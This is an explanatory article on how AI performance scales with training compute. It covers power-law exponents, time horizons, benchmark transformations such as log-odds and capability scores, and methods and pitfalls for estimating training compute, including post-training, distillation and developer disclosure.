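# Estimating how AI performance scales with training compute, and how the choice of models changes the answer

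## What the scaling exponent measures

AI models trained with more computation tend to perform better, and the scaling exponent is the usual summary of how much better. It is the exponent b in the power law

Y = A × C^b

where C is a model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training it), Y is a positive measure of its performance, and A is a constant that sets the overall level. Ten times the compute multiplies performance by 10^b. An exponent of 0.454, which comes from two families of open models, makes that a factor of 2.8. An exponent of 0.694, from a line through models of several generations, makes it 4.9. Both figures describe the same outcome, the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, here 50%. So they can be compared directly, and the gap between them grows with every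 further multiplication of compute.

| Exponent | Performance after 2× compute | After 10× | After 100× | Compute needed for 10× performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.454 | 1.4× | 2.8× | 8.1× | about 160× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.694 | 1.6× | 4.9× | 24× | about 28× |

### From models to a fitted line

A language model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts using text split into word fragments called tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training compute is commonly approximated as C = 6 × parameters × tokens. By this formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP).

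Performance is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Time horizons are also based on a set of tasks. The research organisation METR timed skilled people on its tasks to determine how long each one is, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted probability of success is 50%.

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into a straight line:

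log Y = log A + b × log C

A log-log regression plots each model's log performance against its log compute, then finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of that line is the estimate of b. A constant slope in logs also implies a power law, which *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives by integrating that slope.

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect b, because switching from base 10 to natural logs stretches both axes by the same factor, 2.303. The base does matter when performance is on another scale. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed the natural log-odds of models' MMLU-Pro scores on the base-10 log of compute. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the natural log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Their slope is 0.789,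 so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. With compute in natural logs, the same line has a slope of 0.343. Neither slope can be compared with 0.454, which is in different units.

A different collection of models would have given a somewhat different slope. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation, and for the slope of 0.789 it is 0.192. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the slope, here from roughly 0.41 to 1.17. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals built this way should contain the true slope in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Slopes in this interval mean that tenfold compute multiplies the odds by 1.5 to 3.2.

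Growth rates estimated from shorter spans of data have much wider intervals. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period after February 2022 alone, it estimated a similar rate of 4.4-fold a year, but with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

### Laboratory scaling laws and observational estimates

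AI forecasters took the straight line on log scales from experiments in which one team trained many models with the same recipe, meaning the algorithms, data and methods behind a model, apart from the amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single collection of web text. They recorded each model's loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next, so lower loss is better. Their loss exponent, which measures how fast loss falls as compute grows, was about 0.050, provided the developer splits each compute budget well between model size and data. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%. They saw no bend in the trend at the upper end of their data, but noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero.

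A loss exponent of 0.05 is consistent with a time-horizon exponent of 0.454, because a modest fall in prediction loss can accompany a large change in the tasks a model can finish.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's, and fitted a formula that keeps model size N and training tokens D apart:

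L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect predictor cannot know the next word for certain. When a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the other two terms both shrink in proportion to C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The loss above E, rather than the total loss, therefore follows a power law in compute.

The two teams also disagreed about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, a training setting. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. To test their revised advice, Hoffmann's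 team trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and over four times the data. With the same compute, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

Forecasters can rarely run experiments of this kind at the scale they care about, so they use models that companies have already released as data. Mertens and colleagues assembled 809 models from many developers, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Such a sample includes the largest models and covers the abilities people want to predict. It also mixes training recipes, and the results scatter far more than in laboratory experiments. Compute, release period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in log-odds, whereas laboratory loss curves commonly explain more than 99% of the variation. Among the main developers' models, those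 at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into score 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, even after adjusting for developer and release period.

### One set of runs, two exponents

The exponent can be poorly determined even when the curve fits the data closely. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained a series of language models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted loss to compute in two ways, using the same training runs. A pure power law, with no irreducible loss, gave an exponent of 0.044. Adding an irreducible loss, with its value also fitted (about 0.99), gave 0.065.

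The exponent of 0.044 describes how fast total loss falls, while 0.065 describes how fast the part above the floor falls. Within the data, the two curves are hard to tell apart. For a run of 100 petaFLOP-hours (a petaFLOP-hour is 3.6 × 10^18 operations), the coefficients in the paper's tables give a loss of 2.58 under either one. At a million petaFLOP-hours, far past the largest run, the pure power law predicts a loss of 1.74 and the curve with a floor predicts 1.86. The pure power law reaches 1.86 with roughly a fifth of the compute that the other curve requires. Both fits have an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.998, so R² is little help in choosing between them.

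The exponents also depend on which operations are counted as compute. When Ferbach and colleagues included the operations that convert tokens into and out of the model's internal representation, the pair of exponents became 0.048 and 0.074. Their survey of earlier work also explains an apparent threefold disagreement between the two founding papers. Hoffmann's data imply an exponent of 0.154 for the reducible loss, but a pure power law fitted to the same data gives about 0.05, in line with Kaplan's.

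Other sets of runs show the same problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and found that leaving out the irreducible loss changed the exponent on model size by nearly a factor of two. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published ladders of models for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard fitting procedure returned. At 300 times the largest training run, the most and least optimistic of these curves differed by between 14-fold and 146-fold in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, but better optimisation would not remove all of it. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

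In these cases, one team controlled everything. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, an exponent describes the measured model family over the interval used for the fit. A regression on released models mixes several families and usually has little data near the scale of interest.

### Fixed recipe or successive generations

People use "the exponent" for two different quantities. The first is how much performance improves with compute when the recipe is held fixed, as when a developer trains the same kind of model again with ten times the compute. The second is how much performance has risen with compute across generations of models, while recipes were also improving. The laboratory exponents above measure the first, for loss. A line fitted through several years of released models measures the second unless the analyst adjusts for the change in recipes.

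A simple model connects them. Suppose a better recipe acts like extra compute, so that performance depends on A × C, where A now stands for the efficiency of the recipe. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this form, and with a power law it gives

growth of log Y = b × (growth of log C + growth of log A)

If the fixed-recipe exponent is 0.5, compute grows fourfold a year, and recipe improvements are equivalent to doubling compute each year, then effective compute grows eightfold a year and performance grows by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. An analyst who plots performance against actual compute sees a 2.8-fold gain for every fourfold increase and reports an exponent of 0.75. This exponent accurately describes the period, but it overestimates how much today's recipe would gain from more compute. For ten times the compute,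 it predicts a 5.6-fold gain, while the true gain is 3.2-fold.

Real models show the same thing. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* points out that Qwen2 72B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, had a much longer time horizon than OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 with roughly the same training compute, so a slope on compute can't explain the difference. A line fitted to pooled models will be too steep if bigger models tended to have better training recipes, and too shallow if smaller ones did.

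The simple model assumes that changing the recipe shifts the line without changing its slope, but this is only sometimes true. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM networks. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale and its exponent was larger. But they found almost no difference in exponent between a modern transformer and one without several of the improvements made since 2017. All of their models were tiny (under 30 million parameters), but the result offers some support for using one fixed-recipe exponent across recent language models, and much less for using it over a history that includes earlier designs.

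Forecasters mostly want the fixed-recipe number. One use is to project a slowdown in compute. If training compute went from growing fourfold a year to growing twofold, a fixed-recipe exponent of 0.5 implies that the direct contribution of compute to performance would drop from a doubling each year to a 1.4-fold gain. (Recipes might improve more slowly too, since finding better ones also takes compute.)

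The exponent's other use is to divide past progress between compute and algorithms. Published splits vary. Epoch AI credited about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI-driven research, adopts an algorithmic share of 46% for growth in time horizons and allows a range of 31% to 71%. The split depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose time horizons grew tenfold while compute grew thirtyfold. With an exponent of 0.454, compute accounts for a 4.7-fold gain and better algorithms for the remaining 2.1-fold. With 0.694, compute alone accounts for a 10.6-fold gain, more than the whole increase, which leaves no contribution from algorithms. This happens because the higher exponent already includes the algorithmic progress that the calculation is meant to separate out.

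## Choosing a scale for benchmark performance

A power law describes a quantity that can keep growing, but a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. An analyst therefore has to transform the score before fitting a straight line, or replace it with a measure that has no upper limit. Each choice makes a different assumption about what stays constant as compute grows.

| Outcome | What a straight line assumes about each tenfold increase in compute | Where it fails |
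|---|---|---|
| Raw score | It adds the same number of percentage points | Near the floor and the ceiling |
| Log accuracy | It multiplies the score by the same factor | Near the ceiling |
| Log error | It divides the error rate by the same factor | Near the floor |
| Log-odds | It multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor | Noisy at both ends |
| Capability score | It adds the same number of capability units | Too little overlap between models and benchmarks |
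| Log time horizon | It multiplies the length of task by the same factor | Few models, and tasks that are too short or too long |

### One pair of models on three scales

In the data that Mertens and colleagues assembled, Meta's Llama 2 70B scores 30.2% on MMLU-Pro with 10^23.9 FLOP of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 84.6% with an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP. The difference in compute is 3.7 powers of ten, or 8.52 in natural logs.

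Accuracy rises from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of ln(0.846/0.302) = 1.03 in log accuracy. Dividing by 8.52, the increase in the natural log of compute, gives a slope of 0.12 per natural-log unit of compute. The error rate falls from 69.8% to 15.4%, a change of 1.51 in natural logs, so the slope in log error is 0.18, counting a fall in error as positive. The odds of a right answer rise from 0.43 to 5.49, a gain of 2.54 in natural log-odds. This gives a slope of 0.30 per natural-log unit of compute, or 0.69 per tenfold increase in compute.

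All three slopes describe the same two models in different units. Log-odds equal log accuracy minus log error, so the slope of 0.30 is the sum of the other two.

Two points can illustrate the units but can't be used to estimate the exponent, because these models also differ in developer, release date and training recipe. They can still show what each scale implies at other amounts of compute. The table lists values from each line near the middle and one power of ten beyond the points in both directions.

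| Outcome | Slope per natural-log unit | Effect of 10× compute | Score at 10^22.9 FLOP | At 10^25.8 | At 10^28.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log accuracy | 0.12 | score × 1.3 | 23% | 51% | 112% |
| Log error | 0.18 | error ÷ 1.5 | −5% | 68% | 90% |
| Log-odds | 0.30 | odds × 2.0 | 18% | 61% | 92% |

Log accuracy produces a score above 100% just above GPT-4.5, and log error produces one below 0% just below Llama 2. Log-odds avoid this problem because any odds convert back to a score between 0 and 100%. The odds nearly equal the accuracy at low scores and one divided by the error rate at high scores, so log-odds behave like log accuracy at the bottom and log error at the top. Mertens and colleagues chose log-odds because earlier work had found an S-shaped relation between benchmark scores and log compute.

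The three lines also disagree by up to 17 points in the middle, where all of them give possible scores. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model trained with about 10^25.8 FLOP, scores 73.2% in the same data, above all three predictions and closest to the one from log error. But DeepSeek V3 has a much newer recipe than Llama 2, and a better recipe would lift a model above the line on any scale. So we can't tell from this one model whether log error is the better scale or DeepSeek V3 has a better recipe.

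### Floors and ceilings

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Analysts usually correct for this with

Q′ = (Q − g)/(1 − g)

where Q is the raw score and g is the score from guessing. Guessing then gives 0, while a perfect score remains 1. The MMLU-Pro scores above already include this correction. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so g is about 0.1 and the raw scores would be about 37% and 86%. With raw scores, the slope in log-odds would fall from 0.30 to 0.28, and in log accuracy from 0.12 to 0.10. The slope in log error wouldn't change, because the correction divides every error rate by the same number.

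The floor set by random guessing distorts the estimated trend more on harder tests. Epoch AI compared training compute with raw scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than chance, and some did worse because they failed to follow the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. A single line fitted to both groups would understate that increase.

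Low scores remain a problem after correcting for guessing. In Epoch AI's GPQA runs, Llama 2 70B scored 25%, which the correction turns into zero, and 01.AI's Yi-1.5 34B scored 6%, which becomes −25%. Neither corrected score has a logarithm, so a regression on log accuracy or log-odds has to leave out both models.

Scores slightly above chance enter the regression with very large errors. Llama 3 8B got 30%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Within one standard deviation of that score, its corrected score ranges from about 1% to 12%, and its natural log-odds from −4.3 to −2.0. Llama 3.1 405B got 51%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its log-odds range only from −0.8 to −0.5. An ordinary regression gives both models equal weight. Small models are also at one end of the compute range, where an error changes the fitted slope most.

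On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Epoch AI found a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, with much more scatter than on GPQA. Both figures are slopes of the raw score. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for many of the top-scoring models, including OpenAI's o1, so it left them out of both.

A trend that is straight in percentage points will curve in log-odds, and vice versa, because the same gain in points can change the odds by different amounts. On MATH, a 17-point gain from 40% to 57% doubles the odds of a right answer, while one from 75% to 92% nearly quadruples them. Guessing contributes almost nothing to these scores because models have to write out their answers.

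The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of a test's questions are faulty, so a perfect model would score 95%. A model that improves from 90% to 94% cuts its measured error from 10% to 6%, a factor of 1.7, but cuts its avoidable error from 5% to 1%, a factor of five. Log error and log-odds both use measured error, so they understate progress near such a ceiling.

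### Whether accuracy is predictable at all

Researchers long considered benchmark accuracy much harder to predict from compute than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to how evaluators score multiple-choice questions. Scoring starts with the probability a model gives the correct answer out of everything it could have written. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities so that the listed options sum to one, and counts the question as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

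Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each of these quantities tracked compute on individual questions, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

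The rescaling makes performance harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 5%, but also raises one wrong option from 0.5% to 6%. The log-probability of the correct answer has improved a lot, but the model has gone from right to wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how probability moves among the wrong options. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probabilities, did not solve the problem because it depends on the wrong options too.

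These correlations were for single questions, and the models had at most 13 billion parameters. An average over a whole benchmark can be much smoother than its parts. In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reported that a simple curve predicted average accuracy well when one team controlled the recipe. The researchers, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters (20 in the main analysis), they fitted

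−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy after correcting for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They describe this as a power law for log accuracy, and the wording is easy to misread. Taking logs again gives

ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C

so the straight line appears when the outcome is the log of *minus* log accuracy. The exponent α is not the slope in log accuracy, which is instead α × (−ln Q) and shrinks as scores rise. Passing this curve through Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 gives an α of about 0.23. The slope in log accuracy is then 0.28 at Llama 2's score and only 0.04 at GPT-4.5's. The figure of 0.12 calculated earlier is an average over that range.

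Like a log-odds fit, the curve stays between 0 and 100%. When Q is near 100%, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate, so α becomes a log-error exponent.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out any that scored less than five points above chance, and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points, though each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. In a separate comparison, two methods that first predicted loss and then converted it to accuracy had an average error of more than 4 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct curve. The researchers attributed this to errors in the first stage carrying over into the second.

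This is good evidence that accuracy can follow a smooth curve under a fixed recipe, at least over a short extrapolation. It's weaker evidence for using the same curve on released models, whose developers choose very different ratios of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues handled five different ratios by giving parameters and tokens separate terms, as Hoffmann's team did for loss. They also warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe. When they trained models on web text alone, performance on code and mathematics stayed near chance, however much compute they used. Their main comparisons left out a straight line in log-odds, so they don't show which of the two S-shaped curves is better.

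### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark distinguishes between models only over a limited range. Epoch AI points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. As models improve, their scores move quickly through the informative range between these extremes. A regression that spans several years therefore needs a way to link scores on an easy old test to scores on a hard new one.

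Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this by giving every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. Their equation is

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(slope_b × (capability_m − difficulty_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50%. A model far below the difficulty scores near 0%, and one far above it scores near 100%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores move from one end to the other. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, while a test with a wide mix has a shallow one.

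Ho and colleagues started with a table of 1,324 published scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, in which about four-fifths of the cells were empty. Their program set all capabilities and difficulties to zero and all slopes to one. It then adjusted all these values together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. The fit did not use compute or release dates, so the resulting estimates can later be regressed on both.

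For a single benchmark with a slope of one and a difficulty of zero, the equation reduces to log-odds. The capability score is therefore a version of log-odds that can keep rising after any one test has saturated.

The capability scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, because many sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved, or if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty. To settle on one set, Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, at zero and its slope at one.

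Ratios of capability scores are not meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but that does not make GPT-5 1.66 times as capable. Adding 10 to every score would change the ratio to 1.09 and leave the difference at 1.05. Taking the log of a score makes no sense for the same reason, so there is no scaling exponent on this scale. The right regression is of the score itself on log compute, and its slope is in capability units. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's regularly updated version of the scale, uses different units, so an analyst has to rescale slopes before comparing them.

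The method also requires overlap in the benchmarks that different models are tested on. If one group of models had been tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, the scores could not be used to work out how far apart the groups were, because each group's estimates could shift up or down separately. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Relaxing this rule left most estimates similar but produced more outliers. They also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models have yet done well.

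Reducing an AI model's performance to one number loses some information. Claude models do better than their estimated capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the statistical model's average R² was 0.81. The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimated growth rate. When Ho and colleagues refitted the statistical model on 100 random subsets of benchmarks, most estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 capability units per year, with a central estimate of 0.55.

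### Time horizons

A time horizon avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero. It is a length of time, so one model's horizon can meaningfully be twice another's, and a log-log regression gives a true scaling exponent. It also has no ceiling at 100%. Using it assumes that human working time is a good measure of difficulty, and that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks is as much progress as going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

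The set of tasks still imposes floors and ceilings. If a model completes almost every task, its 50% point lies beyond the longest ones, and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A model that fails almost every task has the same problem at the short end. The tasks also mostly involve software. Far fewer models have a measured horizon than have a benchmark score.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the log of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. In their fit, one capability unit adds 3.69 to the natural log of the horizon, which multiplies the horizon by about 40. By this rough conversion, a slope of 0.1 capability units per natural-log unit of compute would correspond to a time-horizon exponent of about 0.37. The conversion adds error that a standard error on the original slope would not include.

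### Testing the choice

The simplest way to check a scale is to plot the residuals, the gaps between the models' actual outcomes and the fitted line, against log compute. They should scatter around zero with no pattern. An arch, with positive residuals in the middle and negative ones at both ends, means that performance on the chosen scale rises more slowly as compute grows, and a U-shape means that it rises faster. In both cases, the fitted slope depends on which models are in the sample. Colouring the points by release year is also useful, because a cluster of newer models with better training recipes can produce the same shapes.

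Another check is to fit a different curve. Mertens and colleagues tried two asymmetric versions of the logistic curve and got very similar results. Ho and colleagues replaced their sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and the R² changed only from 0.864 to 0.868. Such checks show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact curve within the range of the data, but they are weaker evidence about extrapolation. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison of methods, the curve with a bend fitted the smaller runs better than the simple one, with an R² of 0.993 against 0.986, but predicted the larger runs worse.

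A better test is to set aside the models with the most compute, fit each curve to the rest, and see which curve best predicts the scores of the models set aside. The predictions should be converted back to percentage points before they are compared, since an R² for log accuracy and an R² for log-odds measure variation in different quantities.

The analyst should also refit the line without the models near the floor or ceiling, using several cut-offs. If the slope changes a lot, it depends heavily on the noisy ends of the scale. However, a cut-off based on score flattens the line, because among small models it keeps those that happened to do well and drops those that did badly. A cut-off based on compute, such as 10^24 FLOP for GPQA, avoids this.

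It's also possible to keep every model by building the floor into the curve and fitting the raw scores directly:

Q = g + (1 − g) × σ(a + b ln C)

Here b is the slope in natural log-odds per natural-log unit of compute, after allowing for guessing. A below-chance score, like Yi-1.5 34B's, then counts as a poor result instead of being dropped from the data. If the test has faulty questions, a maximum score below 1 can replace the 1 in the bracket, but estimating that maximum requires some models that score close to it.

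## Assembling training-compute figures

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark on it, but usually only the developer knows how much compute went into training it, and most developers don't disclose the figure. Analysts have to estimate it from whatever else the developer has published.

### Two formulas

One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations, using the approximation C = 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. If the developer goes through the data more than once, every pass adds to the token count. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

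The other way starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training calculations. Llama 2 70B took 1,720,320 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s, which each have a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI models, assumes 40% utilisation and gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 9% of the other estimate.

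The two methods can disagree much more. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists the chip-hours for each. The 405B model took 30.84 million hours. At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta reports for most of that run, this gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, against 3.8 × 10^25 from counting operations. The 8B model took 1.46 million hours, which at the same speed gives 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the 7.2 × 10^23 calculated from its parameters and tokens. Either the 8B model used its chips much less efficiently, at about 14% of peak speed, or its hours include work outside the main run. An analyst who applied one utilisation rate to both models would estimate that the larger used 21 times as much compute as the smaller, instead of 53 times, and would get a 30% steeper slope of performance against log compute.

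Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because hardware estimates usually need an assumption about utilisation. Its database has a utilisation figure for only 63 of 3,731 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula for counting operations should include only these active parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the total parameters give 6.0 × 10^25. Mertens and colleagues list 10^25.8 FLOP for this model, which matches the figure from total parameters and is therefore about 18 times too high. The lower figure puts DeepSeek V3 even further above the lines through Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5.

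### Disclosures, inferences and guesses

Some developers state their training compute, as Meta did for the 405B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For many other open models, the parameter and token counts are public, so compute can be calculated with the formula. For most leading closed models, neither count is public. The figure of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is an estimate by the website LifeArchitect.ai. Mertens and colleagues used the site's estimates for 16 models because they would otherwise have had to誤 leave out important frontier models, though they acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain. Their finding that the top-scoring model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5.

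Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry and defines the grades as 90% intervals.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× either way | Developer's own figure, or a calculation with little left to assume |
| Likely | within 10× | An important detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | within 31× | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

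If the errors are lognormal, these intervals correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the base-10 log of compute. Random errors of this size usually flatten the fitted slope. Each grade applies to the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its grade indicates.

GPT-4 is in the speculative group. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP from secondhand reports, so the interval is wide, running from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end is below the training compute of Llama 2 70B.

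Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores don't belong in these regressions. When other details are missing, Epoch AI sometimes fits a curve of benchmark scores against compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score. A regression of scores on compute would then recover the curve that produced the estimates, making the fit look better than it is. Epoch AI warns against using the estimates this way, and its database records the estimation method, so they are easy to filter out.

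Developers have disclosed less about their models as the models have become more commercially valuable. OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3 but withheld GPT-4's architecture and training compute. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) says the documentation for OpenAI's later models is scattered across system cards and launch posts. According to *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), by early 2025 the developers of most notable new models had released no energy or emissions figures, compute data or model weights. Of the 14 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run.

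The index also found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute. The missing figures are therefore concentrated at the high-compute end of the graph, where a single point can move the fitted line the most. Epoch AI's full database has compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%).

### Deciding what to count

**Post-training.** Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training now uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts at a task. Epoch AI's compute field is meant to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning, but the database lists fine-tuning compute separately for only 260 models. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula usually covers only pretraining, because developers rarely report the figures for post-training.

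Leaving out post-training compute doesn't change the slope if post-training adds the same proportion to every model's compute, since every point then shifts sideways by the same distance on a log scale. If the proportion grows with scale, the omission distorts the slope. Suppose two models differ 100-fold in pretraining compute, and reinforcement learning doubles the total for the larger one only. The true difference is 200-fold, so a slope based on pretraining compute alone is 15% too steep.

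In an older case, including two such models lowered an estimate of compute growth. DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute to generate training data by simulating games. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of frontier models (those in the top 10 by compute at release) had grown 3.3-fold a year since about 2018 with both systems included, and 4.2-fold a year without them.

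Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their scores depend on the compute used during the test as well as in training. The same model can therefore have different scores at different reasoning settings, with no change in training compute. Mertens and colleagues excluded 10 reasoning models for this reason, and found that scale explained less of the progress at the frontier when they added these models back. Ho and colleagues kept reasoning models, and used the highest score where a model had several. Both choices are defensible, but when reasoning models are included, the slope on training compute also includes some of the benefit of longer reasoning if models with more training compute tend to reason for longer. An analyst who includes them should at least use comparable reasoning settings and also report the slope without them.

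In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B, which took 1.46 million chip-hours to train, with a distilled version from DeepSeek that took about 610 and scored higher on two hard tests. The paper describes this as a reduction in compute of over 99.9%. But DeepSeek started from Meta's finished model, so the distilled model's total should include the 1.46 million hours. Counting only the distillation step would understate its compute by 3.4 orders of magnitude. Even the full sum omits the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model that produced the training examples.

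If the teacher processes every training token alongside the student, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) gives the compute as

C = 6 × student parameters × tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

With an 8B student and a 405B teacher, adding the teacher's forward passes on the training data brings the total to about 18 times the student's compute alone. This total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which may be shared among many students.

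The omission can affect headline results. Mertens and colleagues report a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, from 10^23.1 FLOP to the 10^21.4 FLOP listed for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling it. Training that parent on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly 300 times Minitron's listed figure and more than the 10^23.1 FLOP at the start of the comparison. Minitron therefore shows no fall once its parent's training is counted, though other small models might.

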